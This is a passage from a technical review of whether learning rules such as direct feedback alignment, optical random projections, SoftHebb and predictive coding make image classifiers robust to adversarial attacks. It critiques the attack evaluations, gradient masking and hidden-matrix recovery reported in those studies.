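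Two of the attacks, NES and bandits, estimate the gradient from changes in the loss. NES adds Gaussian noise $\delta_i$ to the image $N$ times and weights each noise pattern by the loss it produces:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\,\mathcal{L}(x+\sigma\delta_i,\,y).$$

Bandits improves on this by using the fact that gradients tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels and successive steps. The parsimonious attack pushes whole blocks of pixels to the upper or lower limit of the permitted range and searches for the combination that raises the loss most, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

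On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the success rate of the NES attack by 5 percentage points and that of the bandits attack by 10. On CIFAR-100, it lowered both by about 1 point. Neither attack was at its best, since the smallest noise level $\sigma$ that Cappelli and colleagues tried for NES was 0.05, which is larger than the perturbation limit of about 0.03. The parsimonious attack was much stronger, fooling the undefended network on every image and the defended one on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images.

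The ablation compared networks with and without the binarization and the random projection $|Ub|^2$. All of them were trained with the hybrid method to a similar accuracy. The table gives the approximate effects on CIFAR-10 and includes the transfer attacks, which the next subsection describes.

| Network trained with the hybrid method | Bandits: success rate | Parsimonious: success rate | Transfer attack |
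|---|---|---|---|
| No further component | No protection | Reference | Resistant |
| With binarization | 5 points lower | 20 points lower | Equally resistant |
| With random projection | 5 points lower | Almost unchanged | Less resistant |
| With both (the OPU) | 20 points lower | 40 points lower | In between |

DFA training therefore did not protect the network against attacks that estimate a gradient. Cappelli and colleagues were not surprised, because they regard DFA as BP with noisier gradients, and the extra noise in training should make little difference to such an attack on the finished network. In the abstract of the conference version, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2022) nevertheless credited hybrid training with robustness to black-box attacks in general, although the 2021 ablation supports this only for transfer attacks.

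The protection from binarization may be a form of masking. A small change to the image alters the bits only if it moves some unit's signal across zero. Otherwise the output scores do not change, so they give no indication of which direction to search. Cappelli and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the binary layer makes the loss harder to navigate even for attacks that don't use gradients. If so, the 30% of CIFAR-10 images that survived the parsimonious attack may have adversarial examples that the search missed. The attack had stopped improving within its 15,000 queries, but it may have stalled at a poor solution.

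The experimenters knew $U$ in the simulation, so they could have checked by running PGD with the correct matrix and a smoothed sign function. LightOn's second study, *ROPUST*, later included a test of this kind.

### Transferred attacks and features trained with DFA

The transfer attacks give the most interesting result for the learning rule. Cappelli and colleagues ran PGD on a VGG-16 trained with BP and tested the resulting images on other networks, counting only images that both source and target had classified correctly. To build the defended target, they trained an ordinary VGG-16 with the hybrid method, then placed the OPU on top of its convolutional layers and fine-tuned only the classifier.

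Under attack, this network was more accurate than a BP-trained target by 15 to 45 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 10 points on CIFAR-100. A second version, with about 5 points lower clean accuracy, was even more resistant. The ablation showed that the hybrid training was responsible for the whole effect. A VGG-16 trained this way without an optical layer resisted the transferred images better than the same network with one.

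This is the best evidence from the feedback alignment family that the learning rule changes the trained function in a way that affects adversarial robustness. The attack did not use $B$, so misleading feedback cannot explain the result. The networks in the ablation had similar clean accuracy, which rules out accuracy differences, the other common explanation. The finding also fits the earlier observation by Refinetti and colleagues that DFA's feedback matrices bias a network towards particular solutions.

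But as with Zee and colleagues' EKDAA networks, the advantage may only reflect a mismatch between source and target. The baseline target had the same architecture and learning rule as the source, while the DFA-trained target shared only the architecture. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that hybrid training finds a different optimum, so attacks on BP features transfer poorly to DFA features. They did not report an attack using examples computed on a DFA-trained network, which would test this explanation.

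The choice of source network can greatly affect accuracy on transferred examples. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that applies a secret transformation to every image. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, its accuracy was 81.9% on examples from an ordinary network and 39.2% on examples from an adversarially trained one. This difference is about as large as the biggest transfer advantage of the DFA features. Similarity between source and target can also hide a weakness in truly robust networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), training on PGD examples improved resistance to transferred images from every kind of source except other PGD-trained networks.

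An even more direct test would run PGD on each network using its true input gradient, rather than transferring attacks. This is possible for the VGG-16 trained with the hybrid method but without an OPU, because it has no hidden weights and no binarization. Comparing several such networks with BP-trained ones of equal accuracy would show whether the DFA features are more robust or merely different.

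Akrout's results give some reason for doubt, because adversarial examples made on a BP network fooled his FA networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the two studies are hard to compare because his networks used random feedback in every layer, and his perturbations were large enough to do harm even in poorly chosen directions.

### ROPUST

The second LightOn defence starts from networks that are already robust. For Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, the starting point was nine models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. They froze the convolutional layers and replaced the classifier with a fully connected layer $W_1$, an OPU with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, and a final layer $W_3$:

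$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_3\,\left|U\,\mathrm{sign}(W_1 h)\right|^2\right),$$

where $h$ is the output of the convolutional layers. Ten passes through unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which took as little as ten minutes on one graphics processor, were enough to train the new classifier. DFA trained only $W_1$.

They evaluated the result with RobustBench's four attacks, which run in sequence, each on only the images that the model still classifies correctly. APGD-CE and APGD-T are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and are unrelated to the averaged PGD in BioTorch's benchmark. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square. For the gradient attacks, they again replaced the transpose of $U$ with a random matrix. Robust accuracy rose for all nine models, and clean accuracy fell noticeably for only one. The defended models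 were also more robust than the original models to adversarial examples computed on the originals.

The ablation is more informative than these gains, though it covered only one of the nine models and used a simulated device. When the attacker knew $U$, accuracy under APGD dropped sharply. Adversarial examples therefore still existed, and much of the protection came from the attacker not knowing $U$. Removing the binarization or the squaring made no difference to this attack.

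Replacing DFA with BP also caused a large drop, which Cappelli and colleagues interpret as evidence that DFA produces partially robust features. That is possible, but DFA had little room to do so because the convolutional layers were frozen and it could shape only one layer. The comparison also doesn't show whether the BP version was easier to fool or gave the same flawed attack a better direction. Training $W_1$ with DFA and with BP, then attacking both versions with the correct $U$, would distinguish these explanations.

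In ROPUST, no component made much difference to the transfer results either, whereas in the first study DFA training accounted for the entire transfer advantage. This difference makes sense if the advantage lies in the convolutional features, which DFA influenced only in the first study.

None of the components explained the improvement against Square. Retraining the original fully connected classifier from scratch on unaltered images produced the same gain, without DFA, an OPU or anything secret, and Cappelli and colleagues could not explain why. Any study of learning rules that retrains a classifier may therefore improve its result against Square for reasons unrelated to the rule. To exclude this, such studies need a BP control that goes through the same retraining.

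### Recovering the hidden matrix

An attacker with access to the OPU can feed it chosen patterns and try to work out $U$ from the recorded intensities. This is difficult because the camera measures only $|Ub|^2$, which loses the phase (the angle in the complex plane) of each complex entry of $Ub$. Recovering the lost phases is called phase retrieval.

Cappelli and colleagues argued that this is too slow and imprecise to threaten their defence. For about $10^4$ inputs and $10^5$ outputs, they put the time needed at 72 minutes for a relative error of 32% and 19 hours for an error of 8%. The second figure assumes that halving the error takes four times as long.

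The 72-minute figure comes from *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019), which used the same kind of device. The method sends in a test pattern $\xi$, several reference patterns $v_s$ and the differences $\xi - v_s$. For one row $u$ of the matrix $U$, the camera readings then give the distances between the complex numbers $u\xi$ and $uv_s$. The distances to three or more reference points that do not lie on a line determine $u\xi$, including its phase. Once the phases are known, $U$ can be found by solving linear equations.

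Their results make the defence look considerably weaker than the quoted figures do. The 32% is the error of *images* reconstructed with the recovered matrix, not the error of the matrix itself. At a given image size, longer runs reduced this error because they recovered more rows, which gave more measurements per image. The extrapolation to 19 hours is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to recover $U$ more precisely. The matrices in the two defences were also far smaller than the one in the example.

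| Use of the matrix | Inputs × outputs | Entries | Recovery time | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box tests and ROPUST | 512 × 8,000 | 4.1 million | – | – |
| Transfer tests and first ablation | 1,024 × 8,000 | 8.2 million | – | – |
| Gradient-free tests (simulated) | 2,000 × 10,000 | 20 million | – | – |
| Gupta and colleagues, smallest | 1,024 × 32,768 | 34 million | 0.97 minutes | 10.2% |
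| Gupta and colleagues, largest | 16,384 × 196,608 | 3.2 billion | 72 minutes | 32.0% |

The largest matrix has nearly 800 times as many entries as the one in ROPUST. At the smallest example's rate, recovering ROPUST's matrix should take well under a minute of computation. LightOn could use much larger matrices, with up to about a million inputs and outputs, but neither study tested the defence at that size.

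*ROPUST* does include attacks that use partial knowledge of $U$. Cappelli and colleagues first modelled an attacker who holds the matrix

$$U' = \alpha\,U\odot M + (1-\alpha)R,$$

where $R$ is an unrelated random matrix, $\alpha$ sets the precision and $M$ selects the columns that the attacker has recovered. Robust accuracy fell abruptly once $\alpha$ and the share of known columns passed a fairly low threshold, so crude knowledge was enough. They then ran the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues in numerical experiments and placed it on the safe side of the threshold, where the defended model was still more robust than the original. Their explanation was that the algorithm finds a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs well but does not resemble the true $U$.

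An attacker may not need a matrix that resembles $U$. Multiplying a row $u$ by a number $e^{i\theta}$ rotates all its entries by the same angle and leaves the measured intensity unchanged. It also leaves the derivative unchanged:

$$\frac{\partial |ub|^2}{\partial b_k} = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\overline{ub}\;u_k\right),$$

because the rotation of $u_k$ cancels the opposite rotation of $\overline{ub}$. Gupta and colleagues point out that their method recovers each row only up to such a rotation or a mirror image, which is harmless in many applications. It is harmless here as well if the attacker uses the recovered matrix throughout the gradient calculation. Compared with $U$ entry by entry, however, a functionally perfect copy can look completely wrong. Cappelli and colleagues' measure of precision does not allow for this, and they describe no step that aligns the rows before comparing them.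 Their phase retrieval result therefore probably overstates the security of the hidden matrix.

They also maintained that the squaring prevents trivial retrieval. Two years later, Ohana, Hesslow and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Optical Random Projections Without Holography*, showed how to undo most of it with simple arithmetic. Ruben Ohana had been a co-author of both defence papers. For a fixed reference pattern $v$, three intensity readings give

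$$\frac{|Uv|^2 + |Ub|^2 - |U(v-b)|^2}{2\,|Uv|},$$

which equals the real part of $Ub$ after a fixed rotation of each row, and is therefore linear in $b$. They used this to measure a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries on a LightOn device. A single reference pattern gives only one of the two components of each complex number, so a full copy of $U$ needs at least one more. The purpose of their paper was fast linear algebra, and they did not try the method on either defence.

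### Attacks on similar defences

Nobody appears to have published an attack that breaks either LightOn defence, or an independent reproduction of either one. Attacks on comparable systems suggest how an attack on these defences might work.

Rusu and colleagues developed an attack on secret transformations that requires no access to the secret component, not even queries. The attacker keeps the known classifier weights fixed, replaces the hidden part with a trainable network, and trains that network until the whole model classifies ordinary images correctly. The attacker then runs gradient attacks on this substitute model and uses the resulting images against the real target. One published defence with a secret key had 97.0% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy under this attack was 0%. Rusu and colleagues' own defence kept about 35% robust accuracy, so the attack is not guaranteed to succeed.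 The LightOn networks meet the attack's requirements because the attacker knows every layer above and below the OPU.

An attacker who can query the hidden component has an easier task. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked classifiers that receive images from a camera's built-in processing chip, whose workings are secret and not differentiable. They trained a neural network to imitate the chip and used it to compute attacks that fooled the real system in 92% of cases. Attacks often failed when the imitation had only learned to produce similar-looking images. They became reliable after the researchers trained the imitation further on slightly perturbed versions of the target images, which taught it how the chip responds to small changes. A random matrix used in place of $U$ contains no information about how the device responds.

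Research on analog memory chips, which store weights as electrical conductances, supports the same conclusion. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) reports that in earlier work, such hardware gave substantial protection against attackers who were unaware of it, but most of this protection disappeared when attackers could run their attacks on the hardware itself.

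Some protection may remain if the hardware is noisy. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues at IBM (2024) let attackers estimate a chip's actual weights from its inputs and outputs. These attacks worked better than ones computed on a software model of the chip, but the chip's random noise still made them succeed less often than attacks on conventional digital hardware. An OPU offers less of this protection. When Ohana and colleagues checked whether their reconstructed projections added up as linear ones should, the leftover error, probably camera noise, was only about one thirteenth the size of the signal.

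## Hebbian learning

Hebbian networks have no feedback path, so they avoid the problem of a misleading one. Each connection in their hidden layers learns only from the activity of the neurons it joins, and only the output layer learns from labels. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues, 2021) reported that such a network withstood a strong white-box attack on handwritten digits much better than a network trained with BP. Random feedback cannot explain this result, so either the network computes a function that is harder to fool or the attack failed for some other reason.

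### From Hebb's rule to soft competition

Let $x_i$ be the activity of an input and $y_k$ the activity of a neuron that receives it. The basic Hebbian update is

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,y_k\,x_i.$$

It strengthens a connection whenever both ends are active, so if activities are never negative, the weights can only grow. Oja's rule, from 1982, adds a decay term to prevent this. For a linear neuron with output $y_k = \sum_i w_{ik}x_i$, it is

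$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,y_k\,(x_i - y_k w_{ik}).$$

The neuron's weight vector settles at length 1 and points along the first principal component of the data, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Several neurons following this rule alone would all learn the same component. With winner-take-all competition, only the neuron with the strongest response to an input is active and changes its weights, so each neuron comes to specialise in a different group of similar inputs.

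SoftHebb uses a gentler form of this competition, in which the other neurons stay partly active. For each training image it takes four steps:

1. It divides the image by its Euclidean length, so that every input vector has length 1.
2. Each hidden neuron computes $u_k = \sum_i w_{ik}x_i$. Once the neuron's weight vector also has length 1, this is the cosine similarity between the weights and the image.
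3. A softmax turns these values into activities that add up to 1, using a bias $w_{0k}$ for each neuron and a base $b$ that sets how sharp the competition is:

$$y_k = \frac{b^{\,u_k + w_{0k}}}{\sum_l b^{\,u_l + w_{0l}}}.$$

4. Each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik}).$$

With an infinite base, only one neuron stays active and the rule becomes ordinary winner-take-all learning. With a finite base, every neuron moves a little towards the image, and the best-matching neurons move most. The decay term controls the length of the weight vector, as in Oja's rule. Multiplying the update by $w_{ik}$ and adding over the inputs gives

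$$\sum_i w_{ik}\,\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,y_k u_k\left(1 - \|w_k\|^2\right),$$

which lengthens a vector shorter than 1 and shortens a longer one, provided that $u_k$ is positive.

Moraitis and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions about the data, each weight vector converges to the normalised average of the images in one cluster. A separate update moves the bias towards the logarithm of that cluster's share of the data. The hidden layer thus learns a set of average images, or prototypes, without using labels.

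In the main experiment, 2,000 hidden neurons learned without labels from 100 passes through MNIST. Moraitis and colleagues then froze these neurons and used the labels to train a linear classifier on their activities with the cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent on a single output layer does not need to send errors back to earlier layers, so the whole procedure avoids weight transport.

### The attack and its settings

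The attack was PGD from Foolbox, a library of adversarial attacks. It computes the input gradient by differentiating the classifier's forward pass, which normalises the image and then applies the hidden weights, the softmax and the linear readout. These operations are all smooth unless the image is completely black, and SoftHebb has no substitute backward pass that the software could use by mistake. The attack therefore follows the true input gradient, so a mismatch like the one in networks trained with FA cannot occur.

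The attack settings were also stronger than in most studies of feedback alignment. Moraitis and colleagues ran PGD for 200 iterations from five random starting points, while Berriche and colleagues used five iterations and Lin and Sengupta used three. They tested different numbers of iterations and found 200 sufficient, then searched for a good step size. They report a step size of $0.33\epsilon$, but their calculation, $0.01/0.3$ of $\epsilon$, gives $0.033\epsilon$. The discrepancy hardly matters, because even with the smaller step, the attack can move more than six times $\epsilon$ in 200 iterations.

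The comparison network was the same size, with 2,000 hidden ReLU units, and was trained entirely with BP. In the 2022 revision of the paper, the BP network's clean accuracy was 98.65%, slightly above SoftHebb's 97.80%. PGD reduced the BP network's accuracy to about 50% at an $\epsilon$ of 16/255. SoftHebb's accuracy fell to a similar level only at 64/255, where the BP network's was already zero. On Fashion-MNIST, SoftHebb had lower clean accuracy, at 87.5% against 90.6%, but it overtook the BP network under very small perturbations.

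SoftHebb thus tolerated perturbations about four times as large on MNIST. In the linear example, an attack would need to point about 75° away from the most damaging direction to produce a difference of this size. Clean accuracy does not explain the difference either, because the two networks were less than one percentage point apart on unperturbed images.

Moraitis and colleagues ran several controls to find out which part of SoftHebb was responsible. These included k-means, which divides data into clusters and represents each by its average, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Both methods learn without labels, and both had a linear readout like SoftHebb's.

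| Method for the hidden layer | Units | Hidden activation | Clean accuracy on MNIST | Result under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | 2,000 | Softmax | 97.80% | About half at 64/255 |
| BP | 2,000 | ReLU | 98.65% | About half at 16/255 |
| BP | 2,000 | Softmax | 94.38% | Less robust than SoftHebb |
| SoftHebb | 100 | Softmax | 91.06% | Most robust of the three small networks |
| K-means | 100 | ReLU | 90.61% | Less robust than SoftHebb |
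| PCA | 100 | ReLU | 82.74% | Less robust than SoftHebb |

From these controls, Moraitis and colleagues concluded that SoftHebb's robustness comes from the features it learns, not from its activation function. The BP network with softmax units is the best evidence for this because it has the same hidden activation and size as SoftHebb. K-means is a less convincing control. Its accuracy with softmax units was only 53.64%, so they switched it to ReLU, and the final comparison therefore changed both the activation and the learning rule.

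That low accuracy is also odd, because SoftHebb's weights are, in theory, normalised cluster averages, and K-means produces cluster averages too. If the K-means averages had been scaled to length 1 and used with the same softmax, the two networks should have had similar features and accuracy. The gap suggests that they differed in scaling or in the softmax base. Testing a K-means network with matching settings could show whether SoftHebb's advantage requires a Hebbian rule or just a layer of normalised averages.

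### Could something else explain the gap?

Normalising the input could shrink the perturbation before it reaches the hidden layer, but not by enough to explain the robustness. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an MNIST image has a length of about 9.4. Brightening every pixel by 64/255 would increase this to less than 14, so normalisation would scale the altered image down by about a third at most. It would also shrink the digit by the same factor as the perturbation.

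Saturation is a more serious concern, since it was what made Nayebi and Ganguli's networks look robust. Softmax outputs can saturate when one neuron takes nearly all of the activity, and the gradient then becomes very small. But SoftHebb's competition was much softer than its base of 1,000 suggests. The similarities $u_k$ lie between 0 and 1 if the weights are non-negative, as averages of images are. With equal biases, the best-matching neuron can therefore be at most 1,000 times as active as any other. Even if it matched the image perfectly and the other 1,999 neurons did not match it at all, its share of the activity would be

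$$\frac{1000}{1000 + 1999} \approx 33\%.$$

Unequal biases could sharpen the competition, but the basic design is far from saturation. The final output probabilities could still saturate, but in ordinary single-precision arithmetic the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes entirely only when the correct class's score exceeds every other score by roughly 100. Because the hidden activities add up to 1, each class score is a weighted average of readout weights plus a bias, so a gap that large would require very large readout weights or biases. Complete gradient masking is therefore unlikely. Moraitis and colleagues could have ruled it out by counting the zero entries in the gradient, but they do not report such a count.

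The size of the weights is harder to rule out as an explanation for SoftHebb's greater robustness. SoftHebb holds every hidden weight vector near length 1, while BP lets the vectors grow. Longer vectors amplify every change in the input, and in a softmax layer they also sharpen the competition between units. This alone may have made the BP network with softmax units more fragile. Training that network with BP while keeping its hidden weight vectors at length 1 would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the Hebbian rule.

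Both networks had one hidden layer, so depth cannot explain why SoftHebb did better than BP. The shallow networks do limit how far the result generalises.

Competition between units, or an unusual type of unit, can also change a network's apparent robustness without a Hebbian rule. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) describes networks in which small groups of units compete and the winner is chosen partly at random. These networks were far more accurate under PGD than the baseline, but much of the gain came from the randomness, since they also outperformed a version without it. Randomness is a recognised source of gradient masking, but SoftHebb's competition is deterministic, so it does not have this problem.

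de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the units themselves. On MNIST, networks of his RBFI units stayed above 90% accuracy under attacks that reduced ReLU and sigmoid networks to below 2%. Their true derivatives made ordinary gradient descent difficult, so he trained them with "pseudogradients", which come from substitute functions designed to make learning easier. A derivative that is a poor guide for training may also be a poor guide for an attacker. A convincing test of such units therefore has to include attacks that follow the pseudogradients.

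Moraitis and colleagues report neither a gradient-free attack nor a transfer attack on SoftHebb, which is the largest gap in the evidence for its robustness. They did find that SoftHebb tolerated Gaussian noise better than the BP network. This test uses no gradient, so it indicates that the two networks compute different functions, but noise tolerance is only weak evidence of resistance to an attack. The Square or Boundary attack would take little compute on a small network with 784-pixel images. If either fooled SoftHebb at an $\epsilon$ where PGD had failed, part of SoftHebb's advantage would disappear.

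### Attacks that draw another digit

The images that finally fooled SoftHebb offer indirect evidence that PGD worked properly. In the published examples, a 4 that the network classified as a 0 had begun to look like a 0. The perturbations for the BP network looked like faint, meaningless texture and left the digit easy to recognise. Moraitis and colleagues use a term from earlier work on defences, deflection, to describe SoftHebb's behaviour, because the attacker can change the network's answer only by changing what a person would see.

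An attack that followed a useless gradient would be unlikely to draw a recognisable digit. The linear example also shows why a network of prototypes might behave this way. Suppose that one prototype is an average 4 and another an average 0, with weight vectors $w_4$ and $w_0$. The perturbation that most favours the 0 is

$$v = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_0 - w_4),$$

which brightens the pixels where a 0 usually has more ink and darkens those where a 4 does. The attack adds parts of one digit and erases parts of the other. Weights trained with BP only have to separate the classes, so their differences can lie in patterns that mean nothing to a person.

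The claim about human perception has less support than the claim about accuracy. Moraitis and colleagues' definition requires a person to give the altered image the same label as the network does. They show selected images but did not ask people to label them, so how often this happens was not measured. At a perturbation of 64/255, or about 0.25, SoftHebb misclassified around half of the test images. Since people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3, many of these errors may be ordinary adversarial examples, in which a person would still see the original digit.

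### Dense associative memory

Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield had linked prototypes to adversarial robustness in 2018, in work on dense associative memory. An associative memory stores patterns and, when given a damaged version of one, moves towards the stored pattern that it resembles. The dense version first measures the overlap $m_\mu$ between the current state $s$, which has $N$ entries, and each stored pattern $\xi^{\mu}$. It then combines the overlaps into an energy, where lower energy means a better match:

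$$m_\mu = \frac{s\cdot\xi^{\mu}}{N}, \qquad E(s) = -N\sum_{\mu} m_\mu^{\,p}.$$ With a small power $p$, many patterns contribute to the result. A large $p$ exaggerates differences in overlap, so the closest pattern dominates, much as the winner does in competitive learning.

Krotov and Hopfield turned this memory into an image classifier. It had a feature regime, in which each stored pattern captured part of an image, and a prototype regime, in which the patterns resembled whole images. Adversarial attacks succeeded in the feature regime but failed in the prototype regime, where they led to stored patterns meaningful to people.

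This result often appears alongside Hebbian learning, but Krotov and Hopfield learned the classifier's patterns with BP rather than a Hebbian rule, as Thériault (2026) notes in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*. The networks in both regimes therefore differed in robustness despite having the same learning rule. If prototypes are what protects a network, either a Hebbian rule or BP can provide that protection by learning them.

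Thériault contributes a mathematical model of why the regimes differ. A "teacher" network with one hidden pattern $\xi^*$ produces many noisy examples, and a "student" network has to recover $\xi^*$ from them. The examples act like the weights of a trained classifier, and the student's current guess acts like the image to classify. An attacker replaces a fraction $f$ of the guess's entries with the corresponding entries of a single example to try to make the student end up at that example instead of $\xi^*$.

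The outcome depends on which pull is stronger. In the feature-like regime, a typical example has almost no overlap with $\xi^*$. The altered guess then overlaps with the true pattern by about $1-f$ and with the attacker's example by about $f$. With no random fluctuations in the student, it still recovers $\xi^*$ if

$$f^{\,p-1} < \eta\alpha\,(1-f)^{\,p-1},$$

where $\alpha$ grows with the number of examples and $\eta$ here depends on how noisy they are. Solving for $f$ gives the largest attack that the student survives:

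$$f^* = \frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}{1 + (\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}}.$$

For $p = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, the attacker has to replace half of the entries when $\alpha = 1$ and two thirds when $\alpha = 8$. More examples make the student more robust because they all support the true pattern, while the attacker relies on only one. Simulations with 1,024 entries agreed well with the formula. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

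No such formula is necessary in the prototype-like regime, because each example is already a good copy of $\xi^*$ and a student that moves to one of them still reaches the right answer. An attack that pushes the input towards a stored pattern does no harm if all the nearby patterns are correct.

The model makes the prototype explanation more precise, but it leaves out misclassification, the step that matters most for a classifier. Its teacher has a single pattern, so an attacker has no second class to aim for. Thériault acknowledges that describing misclassification would take at least two patterns. With two classes, the attacker could push a 4 towards a stored 0, and the distance between the two prototypes in pixel space would become important. The model's attack also replaces a fraction of the entries completely, whereas PGD changes every pixel slightly, so $f^*$ cannot predict the $\epsilon$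 at which SoftHebb fails.

### Rules based on reconstruction

Neurons can also compete without a winner. Zhou (2022), in *Activation Learning by Local Competitions*, used the rule

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,y_j\left(x_i - \sum_k y_k w_{ik}\right), \qquad y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}.$$

The sum over $k$ is the layer's reconstruction of input $i$ from the activity of all its neurons. Each neuron learns only from the error in this reconstruction, which pushes the neurons to represent different things. Once the weights converge, the layer reconstructs its input as accurately as PCA with the same number of components.

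Zhou's classifier takes an image and a label as input. The squared activity of its last layer, $\|y\|^2$, estimates how typical the pair is. To classify a digit, the network tries all ten labels and picks the one that produces the most activity. With an extra step that unlearns wrong labels, it reached a test error of 1.36% on MNIST.

Zhou lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the method's advantages but reports no adversarial attack, so there is no attack gradient to assess. The robustness experiments hid the lower part of each digit or drew random lines across it, and neither disturbance was designed to target the network's weak points. When between a quarter and a half of the image was hidden, a backpropagation network made nearly twice as many errors as Zhou's.

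The claim about attacks rests on the idea that a layer able to reconstruct its input is harder to fool. The PCA control in the SoftHebb study gives some reason for caution, because PCA reconstructs its input as well as any linear method with the same number of components can, and it was still less robust than SoftHebb. A proper white-box test would be straightforward. For an image $x$ with correct label $c$, the attacker would lower the gap

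$$g(x) = \|y(x,c)\|^2 - \max_{c' \ne c}\|y(x,c')\|^2$$

until it became negative, using the gradient of $g$ with respect to the image.

The closest thing to such a test came four years later. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained hidden layers with the same update but set every negative weight to zero. About 90% of the weights ended up at zero. For the output layer, they combined a similar Hebbian update with weight perturbation, which changes the weights slightly at random, measures the effect on the error and adjusts the weights accordingly:

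$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\,(E' - E)\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the random change, $\sigma^2$ is its strength, $E$ is the error without the change, and $E'$ is the error with it. This estimates a gradient for the output layer without sending any error backwards.

Inoue and colleagues compared their rule with backpropagation and with a competitive Hebbian rule that Krotov and Hopfield published in 2019, separately from their work on dense associative memory. All three networks had non-negative weights. Inoue and colleagues attacked them with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD, using a step size of 0.01.

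| Learning rule | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Sharp decline | Sharp decline |
| Krotov and Hopfield's Hebbian rule | Gradual decline | Sharp decline |
| Inoue and colleagues' rule | Gradual decline | Stable up to $\epsilon = 0.1$, then a steady decline |

Inoue and colleagues do not state which gradient their attacks used. It was most likely the true input gradient, because their rule has no feedback matrices and they built the networks in TensorFlow, which differentiates the forward pass automatically. However, this gradient may not have been very informative. Each hidden layer subtracted the average activity and then applied a ReLU, which sets every unit below the average to zero and blocks the gradient through it. The BP network used the same kind of normalisation, but the number of blocked units could differ between learning rules. Inoue and colleagues did not run a gradient-free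 attack, which would have avoided this problem.

They attribute their rule's robustness to its partial patterns, which capture the stable central parts of a digit. Sparse weights alone do not explain it, since about 90% of the BP network's weights were also zero and that network failed quickly.

The results of Inoue and colleagues also complicate the prototype explanation. They report that Krotov and Hopfield's Hebbian rule stores complete images, yet the network that withstood PGD was the one with partial patterns. Whole-image weights evidently do not guarantee robustness, but they may still help when competition is strong, because the closest pattern dominates in dense associative memory only when the power $p$ is high. Krotov and Hopfield's rule normally uses steep activation functions, but Inoue and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU units and do not specify which version they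 attacked. If they attacked the ReLU version, many stored images could have contributed to each decision, as in the feature regime.

Testing the same network with only FGSM, a one-step attack, would have made both Hebbian rules appear robust.

### Deeper networks

SoftHebb's robustness result comes from a network with one hidden layer. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé et al. (2022) extended the rule to networks with up to five hidden layers and a linear classifier on top. They trained each layer in turn, without labels, and then froze it. Accuracy reached 27.3% on ImageNet and 80.3% on CIFAR-10, where a BP network of the same depth reached 84.0%. They refer to the one-layer networks when they describe SoftHebb's resistance to attacks.

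The earlier result does not necessarily apply to the deeper networks, because their forward pass is different. In the original network, the forward pass includes the softmax, so the hidden activities always add up to 1. In the deep version, the softmax controls only how the weights change. The signal reaches the next layer through a different activation function, which subtracts the layer's average activity and raises the result to a power. A small change in the image could therefore grow from layer to layer, which the softmax would have limited.

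Deep SoftHebb is a good subject for a fair comparison with BP because their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by less than four points. Running PGD with many steps through the forward weights, then the Square attack on the same images, would test whether SoftHebb's robustness advantage on MNIST holds in deeper networks and on natural photographs.

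## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Unlike Hebbian learning, which sets the hidden weights without any error signal, predictive coding (PC) and equilibrium propagation (EP) use an error signal but have no separate backward pass. The activities of all the neurons settle together into a state of low energy, where energy is a single number that measures how badly the activities fit one another. Each weight then changes according to the settled activity of nearby neurons.

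Papers on both methods tend to credit robustness to the learning rule and the settling process together, but the two can be separated. A learning rule can affect robustness only through the weights it produces. Settling can also affect robustness during classification, if the network still settles then, and it can be added to a network trained with BP. The usual PC classifier does not need to settle once it is trained, so only its weights could make it more robust. A network trained with EP settles every time it classifies an image, so it is harder to tell whether any robustness comes from its weights or from settling during classification.

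### How predictive coding learns

In the usual PC classifier, each layer predicts the activity of the next one. Let $v_l$ be the activity of layer $l$, with $v_0$ fixed to the image $x$. During training, the output $v_L$ is also fixed, to the correct label $y$. The prediction errors and the energy are

$$e_l = v_l - \phi(W_l v_{l-1}), \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|e_l\|^2.$$

For each image, a forward pass sets the initial hidden activities, so at first only the output layer has an error. The hidden activities then move downhill on $F$,

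$$\dot v_l = -e_l + J_{l+1}^{\top}e_{l+1},$$

where $J_{l+1}$ is the derivative of the prediction for layer $l+1$ with respect to $v_l$. Once they stop moving, the weights take a step downhill on the same energy:

$$\Delta W_l = \eta\left(e_l \odot \phi'(W_l v_{l-1})\right)v_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

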